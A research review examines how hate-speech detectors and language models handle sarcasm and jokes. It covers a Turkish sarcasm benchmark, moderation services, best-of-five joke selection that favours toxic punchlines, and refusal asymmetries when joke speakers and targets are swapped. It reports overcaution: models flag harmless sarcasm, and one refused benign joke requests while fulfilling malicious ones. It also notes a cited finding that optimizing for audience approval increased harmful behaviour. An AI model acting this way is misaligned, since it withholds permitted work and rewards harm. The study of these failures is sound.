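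The researchers started from a list of 59 abilities drawn from earlier studies and interviews with 21 people whose organizations deal with online hate. They excluded humor because they wanted only texts with clear right answers, and whether a joke is hateful depends on the values of the person judging it. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but a detector could pass it and still fail on jokes.

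### Turkish hate speech with and without sarcasm

*SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026) tested detectors on 479 Turkish texts labelled separately for hate and sarcasm: 154 plain hateful, 124 plain harmless, 94 sarcastic hateful and 107 sarcastic harmless. Researchers can use the four groups to measure both misses and false alarms and to compare sarcastic texts with plain ones, which neither HaHackathon nor HUHU allows.

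The texts come from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish website where users post short entries under a shared title. Metin and Keküllüoğlu searched for titles about Greeks, Jews or Israel, and immigrants or refugees, then read those whose wording suggested hostile entries. They would skip a title about Syrian cooking but might open one about an influx of Syrians. If only part of a long entry was hateful or sarcastic, they kept only that part.

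In one title, Syrians are accused of invading a beach. A user writes below it that these people got tired fleeing a war and surely deserve to enjoy the beach a little. This entry counts as sarcastic hate. Under another title, a user answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do. That entry counts as sarcastic but harmless.

Three native speakers, including both researchers, labelled every text independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their initial agreement was 0.76 for hate and 0.66 for sarcasm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a sarcastic text, they first worked out what the writer meant and then judged whether that meaning was hostile to a group.

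Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested classifiers and model graders. Each classifier was built on an encoder, a fairly small language model that converts a text into numbers from which the classifier predicts a label. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERTurk and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, on each of two existing Turkish hate speech datasets, SU-HS and Mayda. They trained each of the four combinations with five random seeds. The seed controls the random choices made in training, so using several shows whether a result depends on one lucky run. For the model graders, they prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B with a definition of hate speech but no examples, and ran each model once.

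Each cell in the table gives the figure for plain texts, then the figure for sarcastic ones. The encoders' figures are averages over the five seeds. The false-alarm rates, d′ and c are calculated from the recall (the hit rate), accuracy and text counts that Metin and Keküllüoğlu published.

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, trained on SU-HS | 79% → 37% | 15% → 14% | 1.9 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.7 |
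| BERTurk, trained on Mayda | 82% → 40% | 20% → 23% | 1.8 → 0.5 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on SU-HS | 68% → 29% | 9% → 9% | 1.8 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on Mayda | 66% → 32% | 14% → 27% | 1.5 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% → 82% | 26% → 55% | 2.9 → 0.8 | −0.8 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% → 76% | 42% → 60% | 2.3 → 0.4 | −0.9 → −0.5 |

The encoders missed 60% to 71% of the sarcastic hate, compared with 18% to 35% of the plain hate. The language models caught most of the sarcastic hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm.

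The encoders did about as well overall on the plain texts from Ekşi Sözlük as on test texts from their own datasets, so the move to a new website alone does not explain their poor results on sarcasm.

The results also don't depend much on the random seed. The share of sarcastic hateful texts detected typically varied by one to six percentage points between runs. Of the 94 such texts, 41 were missed by each of the four encoder combinations in most of its five runs, and all 20 trained classifiers missed 23 of those 41.

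Variation across random seeds does not measure how much the results depend on the choice of texts, though. Each sarcastic condition has about a hundred texts, so GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate on similar material could plausibly be between 46% and 65%. Most differences between plain and sarcastic texts are far larger than that uncertainty.

### Why leniency does not explain the misses

None of the six detectors flagged noticeably less of the harmless sarcasm, which they would have done if they had simply become more lenient toward sarcasm.

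For example, the hit rate of BERTurk trained on SU-HS fell from 79% to 37%, but its false alarm rate fell only slightly, from 15% to 14%. If the model had only become more lenient, its false alarm rate would have fallen to between 1% and 2%. GPT-4.1 fits the lenient pattern even less. With its original ability to tell hateful from harmless, it could have caught 82% of the sarcastic hate while flagging only 2% or 3% of the harmless sarcasm, but it flagged 55%.

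The encoders' c rose, but c can rise without a classifier becoming more lenient, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average hateful text and the average harmless one. If sarcasm makes hateful texts look more harmless, this midpoint moves even when the threshold does not, and c rises by half the fall in d′. This accounts for nearly all of the change in c for BERTurk trained on SU-HS, whose d′ fell by 1.11 while its c rose by 0.57. That classifier flagged harmless sarcasm about as often as harmless plain text, but it often missed the hostility in hateful sarcasm.

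Sarcasm made it harder for the language models to tell hateful texts from harmless ones, because they rated sarcastic hateful texts as less hateful than plain ones and sarcastic harmless texts as more hateful. GPT-4.1's d′ implies that, given one hateful and one harmless text, it would correctly pick the hateful one about 98% of the time if both were plain and 71% if both were sarcastic.

GPT-4.1 and BERTurk trained on SU-HS seem about equally able to tell sarcastic hate from harmless sarcasm, and they differ mainly in how readily they label a text as hate. Their d′ on sarcastic texts was almost the same. If a developer lowered BERTurk's threshold until it caught 82% of the sarcastic hate, as GPT-4.1 did, it would flag about 57% of the harmless sarcasm, close to GPT-4.1's 55%. Metin and Keküllüoğlu instead describe two different weaknesses, since the encoders missed sarcastic hate and the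 language models flagged harmless sarcasm.

This calculation depends on the equal-spread assumption, and the researchers did not set out to rank the detectors. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

A more promising option may be for developers to ask a model grader to follow the researchers' labelling procedure, in which raters worked out what a sarcastic writer meant before they judged it. The experiment did not compare prompts, so it is unknown whether this would help.

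### False alarms on harmless sarcasm

GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 59 of the 107 harmless sarcastic texts and Llama wrongly flagged 64, including 46 that both models flagged. Metin and Keküllüoğlu read the texts, and their impression was that many were sarcastic political comments or criticism, but they did not count how many.

The titles may have contributed, because the detectors saw each entry with its title, and a harmless reply under a hostile title could look hostile. But the plain harmless texts came from similar discussions, and GPT-4.1 flagged only 26% of those, so the titles are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

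The share of flagged posts that are actually hateful depends on how common hate is on a platform. In the Turkish set, 47% of the sarcastic texts are hateful, as are 57% of those that GPT-4.1 flagged. If only 5% of a platform's sarcastic posts were hateful, the same error rates would make about 7% of the flagged ones hateful. This estimate is pessimistic, because ordinary sarcasm about the weather or football would probably cause fewer false alarms than sarcasm about refugees. It applies best to political discussion, where Meta has also wrongly removed satire.

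Both language models in this experiment are well behind current ones. The newer models that Sharshar and colleagues tested had much lower false-alarm rates on safe English text jokes, about 8% for GPT-5.2 and 1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro also missed about 37% of the harmful jokes, while GPT-5.2 missed 11%. Here the difference does look like leniency, because the two models have nearly the same d′ (2.7 for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-5.2) but Gemini's c is 1.0 and GPT-5.2's is 0.1. Sharshar and colleagues inspected some of Gemini's answers and thought it often treated harmful jokes as benign humor. But the benchmark has no plain texts, so this leniency may not be specific to jokes.

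The low false-alarm rates may be partly due to the benchmark's guideline, which keeps sensitive themes out of the safe jokes. A pun about elevators is much easier to recognise as harmless than a sarcastic reply to a conspiracy theory about Jews. Harmless jokes about the groups that hateful jokes attack are the hard cases for a detector, and the guideline leaves few of them in the benchmark.

Some models did badly even on these easy examples. ALLaM-7B, a model designed for Arabic and English, caught 91% of the harmful English jokes but also flagged about 44% of the safe ones as harmful.

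### When researchers blame missed mockery

Researchers who analyze detectors' errors often attribute missed hate speech to sarcasm or mockery. They usually base this on reading a sample of errors, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in miss rates between sarcastic and plain texts.

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) compared three language models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two annotators had judged 1,334 of the comments harmful. The examples are mainly attacks on the videos' creators, not on social groups.

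GPT-4.1 caught 84% of the harmful comments, and 89% of the comments it flagged were harmful, a figure known as precision. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 88% with a precision of 77%, and Claude 3 Opus caught 72% with a precision of 92%. The three models differed mainly in their thresholds, as did the two newest models on Sharshar and colleagues' benchmark. Their d′ values were all between 2.5 and 2.8, while c ranged from 0.1 for Gemini to 0.7 for Claude.

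The annotators reviewed 200 disagreements between models and humans, including 50 comments the models had failed to flag. Muminovic reports that these comments often used sarcasm, mock praise or ridicule. One suggested sending a video maker "back to Arkham", the asylum in the Batman stories.

He does not say how many of the 50 misses involved mockery. To tell whether mockery causes misses, one would also need to know how common it was among the harmful comments the models caught. If 60% of all the harmful comments were mocking, and the models caught mocking abuse as often as any other kind, about 60% of the misses would be mocking too. Most abusive comments on entertainment videos may well be mocking.

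Muminovic's category of hostility hidden by humor is also loose. Another of its examples is "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". It is not especially sarcastic, and a reader can take it literally. GPT-4.1's failure to flag it is puzzling, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles humor.

Muminovic also found false alarms, with Claude in particular flagging sarcastic remarks, jokey insults and exaggerated criticism that the annotators considered harmless. He did not count these either, but errors in both directions would fit the loss of discrimination on the Turkish texts.

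A larger study did count types of error, but it did not give jokes their own category. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective. They sent the services about five million queries in 2024, using four English datasets. Two researchers then classified a random sample of 1,086 misses from two of the datasets, using a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a service's score.

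Jokes and sarcasm fell under "implicit hate", a category that also covered other indirect attacks. Its share of the misses ranged from 19% for OpenAI to 28% for Microsoft. Jokes and sarcasm therefore made up at most that share, unless the coders put some of them in other categories. Mock praise, for example, may have gone into a separate category for hateful texts with positive wording, which accounted for another 4% to 9%.

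The coders were unsure about 12% to 18% of the misses and thought another 7% to 12% were not hateful. When the two coded the same sample independently, their agreement was moderate, at 0.59, where 1 is perfect.

Hartmann and colleagues also classified 928 false alarms. Their categories included posts that argue against hate and posts in which members of a group reclaim a slur, but no category covered satire or other humor. They say in their discussion that they showed models often fail on satire, which may be true, but their counts do not establish it.

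### Sarcasm or indirectness

The Turkish results show that detectors do worse on sarcastic texts than on plain ones, but they don't show that sarcasm is the reason, because the two groups contain different texts, which can also differ in vocabulary. One plain hateful example uses an expletive to tell Afghans and Pakistanis to get out of the country, while the sarcastic entry about the beach contains no insult. A detector that relied on hostile vocabulary would catch the first and miss the second, whatever the writer's tone.

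The definition of sarcasm makes this problem hard to avoid. Metin and Keküllüoğlu called a text sarcastic when its intended meaning differed from its literal one, so sarcastic hate is nearly always indirect. The plain hate in their set includes both direct and indirect texts, so the two conditions differ in directness as well as sarcasm.

Commercial services showed a similar pattern on ToxiGen, a dataset that was not collected for its sarcasm. It consists largely of machine-written statements about social groups, and the hateful statements avoid slurs. Civil Comments contains longer comments written by people, with more explicit hate. The table gives the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues report for the two datasets. Half of the texts were hateful.

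| Service | Misses, Civil Comments | Misses, ToxiGen | False alarms, Civil Comments | False alarms, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 52% | 8% | 7% |
| Perspective | 21% | 75% | 3% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 33% or 54% | 17% | 6% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 36% | 58% | 39% |

For OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, the published rate is 33%, but the published accuracy implies about 54%.

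Amazon's service resembles the Turkish encoders. It missed far more of the hate in ToxiGen, while its false alarms hardly changed, and its d′ fell from 2.8 to 1.4. The datasets differ in length and authorship as well as explicitness, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of indirectness. But it suggests that indirect hate could produce the encoders' pattern without any sarcasm.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) provides closer evidence because it separates sarcasm from other indirect language. Its dataset contains 10,000 Persian tweets, of which 31% are hateful. It labels 7% of the hateful tweets as implicit and records whether each relies on a cultural or historical reference, on sarcasm or other figurative language, or on some other indirect technique.

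They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 on most of the tweets. When tested on the rest, it did well on explicit hate but caught only 3.7% of the implicit hate. Cultural and historical references were the hardest for it, followed by sarcasm and figurative language. Tweets with such references made up nearly half of the implicit hate, and the model caught at most about 8% of those tweets, so a detector can fail even without sarcasm.

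The order of difficulty is less certain, because the test portion would have held only about 43 implicitly hateful tweets, of which the model detected one or two. Some tweets also belong to two categories. In one, the writer asks clerics what colour of rope they would prefer, which is both a sarcastic offer and a reference to hanging. When the model misses a tweet like that, nobody can tell which feature caused the error.

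Bokaei and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 without examples. They report that implicit hate made up 22% of the hate it missed, compared with 31% for the fine-tuned model, and conclude that GPT-5 handled implicit hate somewhat better. But GPT-5 missed more hate overall, with a recall of 68% compared with 79%. If those recall figures are for the hateful tweets, GPT-5 missed implicit hate amounting to about 7% of all hateful tweets, and the fine-tuned model missed about 6%. GPT-5 may therefore have had no advantage on implicit hate.

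GPT-5 also tended to flag harmless metaphors as hateful, which may help explain the Turkish false alarms. If a language model tends to flag figurative language in general, it may flag harmless sarcasm because the wording is not literal, whether or not anyone is joking.

*Not All Jokes Land* (2025) tested five language models on workplace jokes, which they rated on a scale from offensive to wholesome. The models did poorly at identifying the offensive jokes, but they did best with irony, so sarcasm does not seem to be the main obstacle here either. Qwen and Llama gave a neutral rating to a joke that deadlines in an Italian office are mere suggestions, like speed limits in Sicily. Recognising the offense depends mostly on knowing the stereotype. The samples were small, with only 83 jokes even in the category for cultural references, so the ranking of humor types could easily change with more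 jokes.

A fairer test would add indirect hate without sarcasm to the four Turkish conditions. For the beach example, a researcher might write a sincere-sounding entry saying that the beach was a nice place for families until recently. If the encoders missed about as many of these entries as sarcastic ones, indirectness would be enough to explain the misses. Sarcasm would explain some of them if the encoders caught noticeably more of the sincere-sounding entries. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 37% and 50% would require about 220 hateful texts of each kind, and the present set has 94 sarcastic ones.

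The answer would affect what a developer should add to the training data. If indirectness causes the misses, subtle insults of any kind should help, and they are easier to find than hateful sarcasm. If sarcasm itself is the problem, the developer would need both hateful and harmless sarcastic examples. A classifier trained on sarcastic examples that were all hateful could learn to treat sarcasm as a sign of hate, which is the mistake the language models make.

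## Language models that write jokes and score their funniness

A developer who wants funnier output can have a language model write several jokes and keep the one that a second model rates funniest. This procedure doesn't measure harm, but it will select harmful jokes if the second model tends to rate them funnier. Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (*Engagement Undermines Safety*, 2026) looked for that tendency in jokes by six open models, which anyone can download and run.

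### Keeping the funniest of five

Dogra and colleagues started from over half a million jokes posted on the Reddit forum r/Jokes, each with a setup and a punchline. They used a classifier to pick out the stereotypical jokes, cut off the punchlines, and discarded any setup that the classifier still found stereotypical. They then sampled 10,000 of the remaining setups. These looked innocuous, but each had originally led to a stereotype, so a model could supply one itself.

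The six models came from the OLMo-2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they are small and now dated. Each wrote five punchlines per setup, for a total of 300,000 jokes. Their instructions were to complete each setup in less than 50 words and make the whole joke funny. One OLMo-2 punchline relies on the stereotype of the drunken Irish and on two meanings of "bar", a standard and a pub counter.

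The researchers measured funniness in two ways. They trained a scorer on the Reddit jokes to predict the logarithm of a joke's upvotes. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the real values on jokes held back from training. They also prompted a model to grade each joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious. The same model rated stereotypes and toxicity on similar three-step scales, and separate classifiers checked for both.

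A pipeline that keeps the funniest completion chooses

j* = argmax H(j)

where H(j) is the humor score of joke j and the choice is among the completions of one setup. Harm does not appear in the formula, so even a small advantage for harmful jokes affects which ones survive. Suppose that one completion in five is harmful, that scores follow a normal curve, and that harmful jokes score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. About 24% of the winners will then be harmful if the pipeline picks from five completions, and 29% if it picks from a hundred. Searching harder for the funniest joke makes the problem worse even though the model that writes the jokes hasn't changed.

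Dogra and colleagues warn of a loop in which evaluators reward harmful jokes and generators exploit this. They tested whether evaluators reward such jokes, but they did not test the full loop because they did not train any model on the winning jokes. In the example above, five rounds of training on the best of five would raise the harmful share to about 44% if the advantage stayed the same. There is some evidence for such a loop outside humor. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models to win over audiences in settings such as elections and social media, and harmful behavior increased in nine of ten cases.

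### Which jokes got the highest ratings

The grader rated 80.9% of the strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 68.7% of the non-stereotypical ones. Subtly stereotypical jokes were not rated hilarious more often than non-stereotypical ones. The difference between toxic and non-toxic jokes was larger than the difference for stereotypes. The table's shares of all jokes are calculated from the published figures in the other two columns.

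| Grader's harm label | Rated hilarious | Share of all jokes | Share of hilarious jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stereotypical | 68.7% | 42% | 41% |
| Subtly stereotypical | 67.9% | 42% | 40% |
| Strongly stereotypical | 80.9% | 16% | 18% |
| Not toxic | 62.1% | 65% | 58% |
| Mildly toxic | 90.5% | 13% | 17% |
| Severely toxic | 83.0% | 21% | 25% |

If a developer kept only the jokes the grader called hilarious, the toxic share would rise from 35% to 42%, but the stereotypical share only from 58% to 59%. The grader called about 70% of all jokes hilarious, so this is a weak filter, and a stricter one might leave a higher proportion of harmful jokes.

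Strong stereotypes appeared in 18% of the jokes that the grader rated not funny, 6% of those it rated amusing, and 18% of those it rated hilarious. This helps explain why the overall correlation between stereotype and funniness is just 0.10. The correlation between toxicity and funniness is 0.21. Squaring these correlations shows that the stereotype label accounts for about 1% of the variation in funniness and the toxicity label for about 4%.

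The trained scorer also slightly favored harmful jokes. Among the winning completions, its average score rose from 0.83 for non-stereotypical jokes to 0.89 for strongly stereotypical ones, and from 0.84 for non-toxic jokes to 0.90 for severely toxic ones. Both increases are about 7%. The gains of 10% to 21% in the paper's abstract are the largest gains in individual models. In Mistral Small, for example, mildly toxic jokes scored 20% higher than non-toxic ones, but severely toxic jokes scored only 4% higher.

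Dogra and colleagues argue that because each setup had several punchlines, this comparison works like a matched one and suggests that stereotypes cause the higher scores. But they had already kept only the funniest punchline for each setup, so each model's remaining stereotypical and non-stereotypical punchlines come from different setups. A setup about marriage might attract both more stereotypes and more upvotes than one about gardening. A better test would compare stereotypical and non-stereotypical punchlines for the same setup before selecting the funniest, which the researchers could do with the jokes they already have.

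The kind of stereotype matters too. For OLMo-2 13B, the researchers broke down the scores by type:

| Type of joke | Mean humor score |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotype | 0.780 |
| Religion stereotype | 0.747 |
| Mentions a group without a stereotype | 0.746 |
| Profession stereotype | 0.678 |
| No mention of such groups | 0.669 |
| Race stereotype | 0.612 |

Only jokes with gender stereotypes scored clearly higher than jokes that mention a group without stereotyping it, and jokes with racial stereotypes scored lowest of all. These scores come from one model, and the mix of setups may differ between the rows, but they do not look like a general preference for stereotypes. They may reflect what r/Jokes users upvote, as Dogra and colleagues suggest for the scorer's results in general.

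### A funny joke can still get a high harm score

These results concern harmful jokes getting higher funniness ratings, which is a different problem from underrating their harm. The grader labelled funniness and harm separately, and the association appears only because it labelled many of the hilarious jokes as toxic. A developer would have found the problem only by having the grader label toxicity as well as funniness.

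The grader tended to give funnier jokes higher toxicity ratings, whereas one would expect lower ratings if amusement made it lenient. HaHackathon's human raters gave funnier jokes slightly lower offense ratings.

The grader could still have rated the harm in these jokes too low. If harmful jokes are much funnier by its standard, the correlation could be positive anyway. To find out, the researchers would have needed trusted harm labels from another source, or the same content in a serious form. The grader's prompt began "Rate this joke", even when the question was about toxicity. Replacing "joke" with "statement" for half of the texts would be an easy way to make a matched comparison.

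The grader also saw no information about who was telling the joke, so the study doesn't bear on how models judge a speaker's intent.

### Two toxicity tools that disagree

The toxicity classifier labelled 71% of the jokes toxic and the grader labelled 35% toxic, so their labels must have differed on at least 36% of the jokes. By the classifier's labels, Mistral Small wrote the highest share of toxic jokes (74%) and OLMo-2 13B the lowest (69%). The grader's labels reversed that order, with OLMo-2 13B highest (44%) and Mistral Small lowest (28%).

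Nobody labelled these jokes by hand, so it is unclear whether the classifier or the grader was more accurate. The classifier was trained on ToxiGen, and jokes may be too unlike that dataset's statements for it to work well. The grader's prompt named the three levels of toxicity without defining them, so the ratings depended on how the model interpreted each level.

Some of the toxicity may also come from the setups. Dogra and colleagues filtered the setups for stereotypes but don't describe filtering them for toxicity. The tools rated each setup and punchline together, so a joke that opens with a murder could be rated toxic whatever its punchline.

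When Dogra and colleagues told OLMo-2 13B to complete jokes without being offensive, the share of stereotypical jokes fell from 60.9% to 51.6%, but the toxic share fell only from 48.2% to 46.3%. For an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the stereotypical share fell from 60.9% to 43.9%, and the toxic share only from 27.1% to 26.1%. They conclude that for many setups the models had no likely way to be funny without being toxic. But an instruction about the punchline cannot remove toxicity from the setup, and it would have little effect on a toxicity measure that reacts to something other than offensiveness. The researchers also don't report how funny the inoffensive jokes were, so the experiment does not show whether avoiding stereotypes made the jokes worse.

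Both tools found about five percentage points more toxicity when the models imitated famous comedians, from Bob Newhart to Lenny Bruce. This increase is more believable than either tool's absolute figure because the two tools agree on it, and a tool that flags too many jokes can still detect a change if its errors stay about the same. Dogra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may reflect the comedians' own material.

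The stereotype measures gave similar totals, 55% from the classifier and 58% from the grader. Neither figure measures how often language models stereotype when they joke in general, because the researchers chose setups whose original punchlines were stereotypical. The models may also have seen some of the jokes during training, since r/Jokes is public, and a model that had memorized a joke could repeat its original punchline.

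Memory could also account for part of the paper's analysis of surprise. Many theories of humor hold that a punchline is funny because it violates an expectation. Dogra and colleagues measured how unexpected a model found its own punchline by its surprisal:

S = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | setup, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the punchline's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and P is the probability the model gave each one. The researchers had expected safety training to make harmful punchlines less probable. For the three Llama and Mistral models, strongly stereotypical punchlines did have a higher surprisal than non-stereotypical ones, 2.75 compared with 2.65. For the OLMo-2 models, the strongly stereotypical punchlines had a lower surprisal, 2.76 compared with 2.83.

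Dogra and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the OLMo-2 models learned stereotypes as part of humor. The change is small, equivalent to a token's typical probability rising from 5.9% to 6.3%. But the researchers note that stereotypes may be predictable in any kind of text. A punchline the models had memorized would be predictable too.

### Headlines that people rated for funniness

A second task added human judgements of funniness. Its headlines came from *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which started with headlines from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Players of an online game had edited these to make them serious, for example by removing "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species". Horvitz and colleagues then had language models turn the serious versions back into satire. Three American students rated each result, and the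 majority decided whether it was funny.

Dogra and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the headlines for stereotypes and toxicity. It marked about 82% of the serious headlines as toxic. The players had usually changed only a few words, so many of these headlines probably kept The Onion's grim or crude subjects, but it is hard to believe that four in five were toxic in any useful sense. The 82% figure is more than twice the share of jokes that the grader marked as toxic for the Reddit setups, even though the researchers had chosen those setups because they were likely to lead to stereotypes.

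Rewriting headlines as satire had no consistent effect on their toxicity ratings. The share rated toxic rose from 82% to 89% for GPT-3.5 and from 82% to 86% for GPT-4, but fell from 83% to 78% for a Mistral model. Stereotypes increased for all three models, and the published percentages imply that the total number of stereotypical headlines rose from 24 to 46 out of 275. Asking for satire seems to have added stereotypes here, although most headlines still had none.

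The human ratings only weakly support the claim that people find harmful output funnier. The counts in the table are derived from the percentages Dogra and colleagues report.

| Model | Stereotypical, funny headlines | Stereotypical, other headlines | Toxic, funny headlines | Toxic, other headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 44 (20%) | 6 of 38 (16%) | 38 of 44 (86%) | 35 of 38 (92%) |
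| GPT-4 | 8 of 39 (21%) | 5 of 55 (9%) | 34 of 39 (87%) | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Mistral | 8 of 34 (24%) | 10 of 65 (15%) | 27 of 34 (79%) | 50 of 65 (77%) |

For every model, stereotypes were more common in the headlines that people found funny than in the others. Across all three models, 21% of the funny headlines and 13% of the others contained stereotypes. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 13. Toxicity had almost no relationship with whether people found a headline funny. Across the three models, 85% of the funny headlines and 84% of the others were rated toxic, and GPT-3.5's funny headlines were toxic less often than its others. Because the measure marks so many headlines as toxic, a relationship would be hard to detect even if there were one.

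Horvitz and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often refused to write jokes on offensive topics but readily edited offensive jokes to remove both the humor and the offense. A researcher could use GPT-4 to write serious versions of jokes for a matched comparison, but would have to tell it to keep the insult. Otherwise the serious version would be less harmful as well as less funny.

### Newer models and other judges of funniness

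Newer models produced much less harmful humor in a similar test. In *Refusal is Not Safety!*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) had five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini, continue humorous texts, as Dogra and colleagues' models did. GPT-5.1 rated the results on the same three-step scales, and human experts reviewed its ratings. Only 3% to 10% of the jokes were toxic, nearly all of them mildly, and 3% to 7% were stereotypical. These results show that Dogra and colleagues' rates are not typical of machine-written humor in general, but not how much models have improved, because the source texts were different.

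The two studies' funniness graders also used the scale very differently. Cui and colleagues' grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated only 1% to 5% of the jokes hilarious and nearly all the others amusing. A pipeline that kept only jokes rated hilarious would discard almost all of its output with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but keep most of it with the other study's grader.

*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) used another classifier, Detoxify, and reported very low toxicity scores for cartoon captions. The captions may have been tame or the classifier lenient, and the scores alone don't show which.

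Models that select jokes do not always favor jokes about social groups. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models on Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately crude party game. In each of 4,947 rounds from an online version, a person had completed a sentence with the card they found funniest out of ten, and the models chose from the same ten. Cards about identity, such as race, gender or disability, made up 3% to 5% of the models' choices and 10% of people's. Four of the five models chose bodily humor in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people.

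Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers the models away from transgressive jokes. A pipeline that used one of these models to pick the winning joke might therefore select fewer jokes about social groups and more about bodily fluids. But the researchers sorted the cards by topic, not harm, and a card can mention a group without demeaning it.

The models' choices poorly predicted what people find funny. They matched the human player's card in only 13% to 18% of rounds, while always picking the card with the best past record would have matched it in 19%. The order of the cards also affected their choices; DeepSeek, for example, chose the third card unusually often. In *HumorGen* (2026), a model judge agreed with the human consensus on 58% of 60 pairs of jokes, though the three human evaluators often disagreed with each other.

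*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared human and model ratings of answers in oogiri, a Japanese game of comic replies. The models overrated replies unrelated to the prompt. Their funniness ratings followed novelty most closely, while people's followed empathy. A model that rates novel jokes as funnier might well give a shocking punchline a high score because it is unexpected, rather than because it contains a stereotype. Developers could test this by checking whether bizarre but harmless punchlines raise scores as much as offensive ones do.

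### Asking for a funnier image

Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni noticed that when they asked ChatGPT to make an image funnier, it could turn a white man driving a car into an obese man in oversized glasses. In their study, *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025), two assistants who did not know the hypothesis entered 150 prompts describing human activities, then asked for a funnier version of each image. They repeated the process, for a total of 600 images. PsyPost describes the results in *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*.

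Members of racial and gender minorities appeared less often in the funnier images, although the researchers had expected those images to show more racial and gender bias. Older people, people with high body weight and people with impaired vision appeared more often, frequently as caricatures. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions and DALL-E drew the pictures, and the researchers traced the shift mainly to DALL-E. Saumure attributes the pattern to developers having worked hardest on the biases that attract the most political attention.

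This resembles the card game, in which the models avoided the topic of identity but not that of bodies. However, the original images were already unrepresentative. Only about 10% featured women, and none featured people with high body weight, so the share of people with high body weight could not fall. It is also unclear whether the fall in the share of minorities is good or bad, because the generator may have stopped making them the butt of the joke or may just have left them out.

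The study covers one system, and image generators have changed since, but newer ones are not necessarily less biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), which did not test humor, found that the share of people who appeared white in pictures of various occupations rose from 57% to 62% over four versions of Stable Diffusion.

Saumure and colleagues measured which people appeared in the images and how they were portrayed, but did not ask any evaluator to rate the harm. Their result suggests that a developer who checked only for mockery of women and racial minorities could conclude that the funnier images were safer, and miss the increase in caricatures of old or overweight people.

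## Language models that judge the same joke from different speakers

The model graders discussed so far rated jokes without knowing who was telling them. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues gave models the same joke, or the same request for a joke, but swapped the people involved and checked whether the responses changed. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4, all well behind current models.

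### Reversing the roles in a request

In the first of three tests, the models had to write the jokes. Kim and colleagues prepared 80 request templates with blanks for a speaker and a target. Half were benign, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle, and half were malicious, such as a request for a one-liner mocking the target's appearance. They filled the blanks with 33 identities from ten categories, always pairing identities within a category. This produced 121 combinations of speaker and target, and 48,400 requests across the five models. Another 13,200 requests named only the target.

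GPT-4o decided whether each response fulfilled the request. A model that answered a malicious request with a friendly joke counted as refusing. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of 1,540 sampled responses.

The main measure is the asymmetric refusal rate:

ARR = |RR(A → B) − RR(B → A)|

Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate changed the most when a joke's speaker and target were swapped, and the pair was wealthy and poor people. It refused requests in which a wealthy person joked about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, a difference of 54 refusals with 80 requests in each direction. Grok 4's gap for the same pair was 3.8 points, or three refusals.

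The gap in Claude's refusals implies that it refused some benign requests and fulfilled some malicious ones. It must have refused at least 54 of the 80 requests for jokes about poor people. Only 40 of the 80 were malicious, so it refused at least 14 benign ones. It refused at most 26 of the requests for jokes about wealthy people, 40 of which were also malicious, so it fulfilled at least 14 malicious ones. In one joke from the study, a rich man in a shop asks where to find the Wi-Fi, and a poor person directs him to the aisle beside common sense.

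A model that wrote every malicious joke would have a gap of zero, so Grok 4's small gap does not show that it handled these requests well. Grok 4 was also not always even-handed: it refused jokes by White people about Black people 25 points more often than jokes by Black people about White people.

### Whether the speaker or the target matters

Reversing the roles changes both who tells the joke and whom it is about. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models refuse jokes from privileged speakers more often, but a model might simply refuse more jokes about poor people, whoever tells them. The requests that named only a target make it possible to check. The researchers use them to calculate a speaker effect:

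SE(A → B) = RR(A → B) − RR(B)

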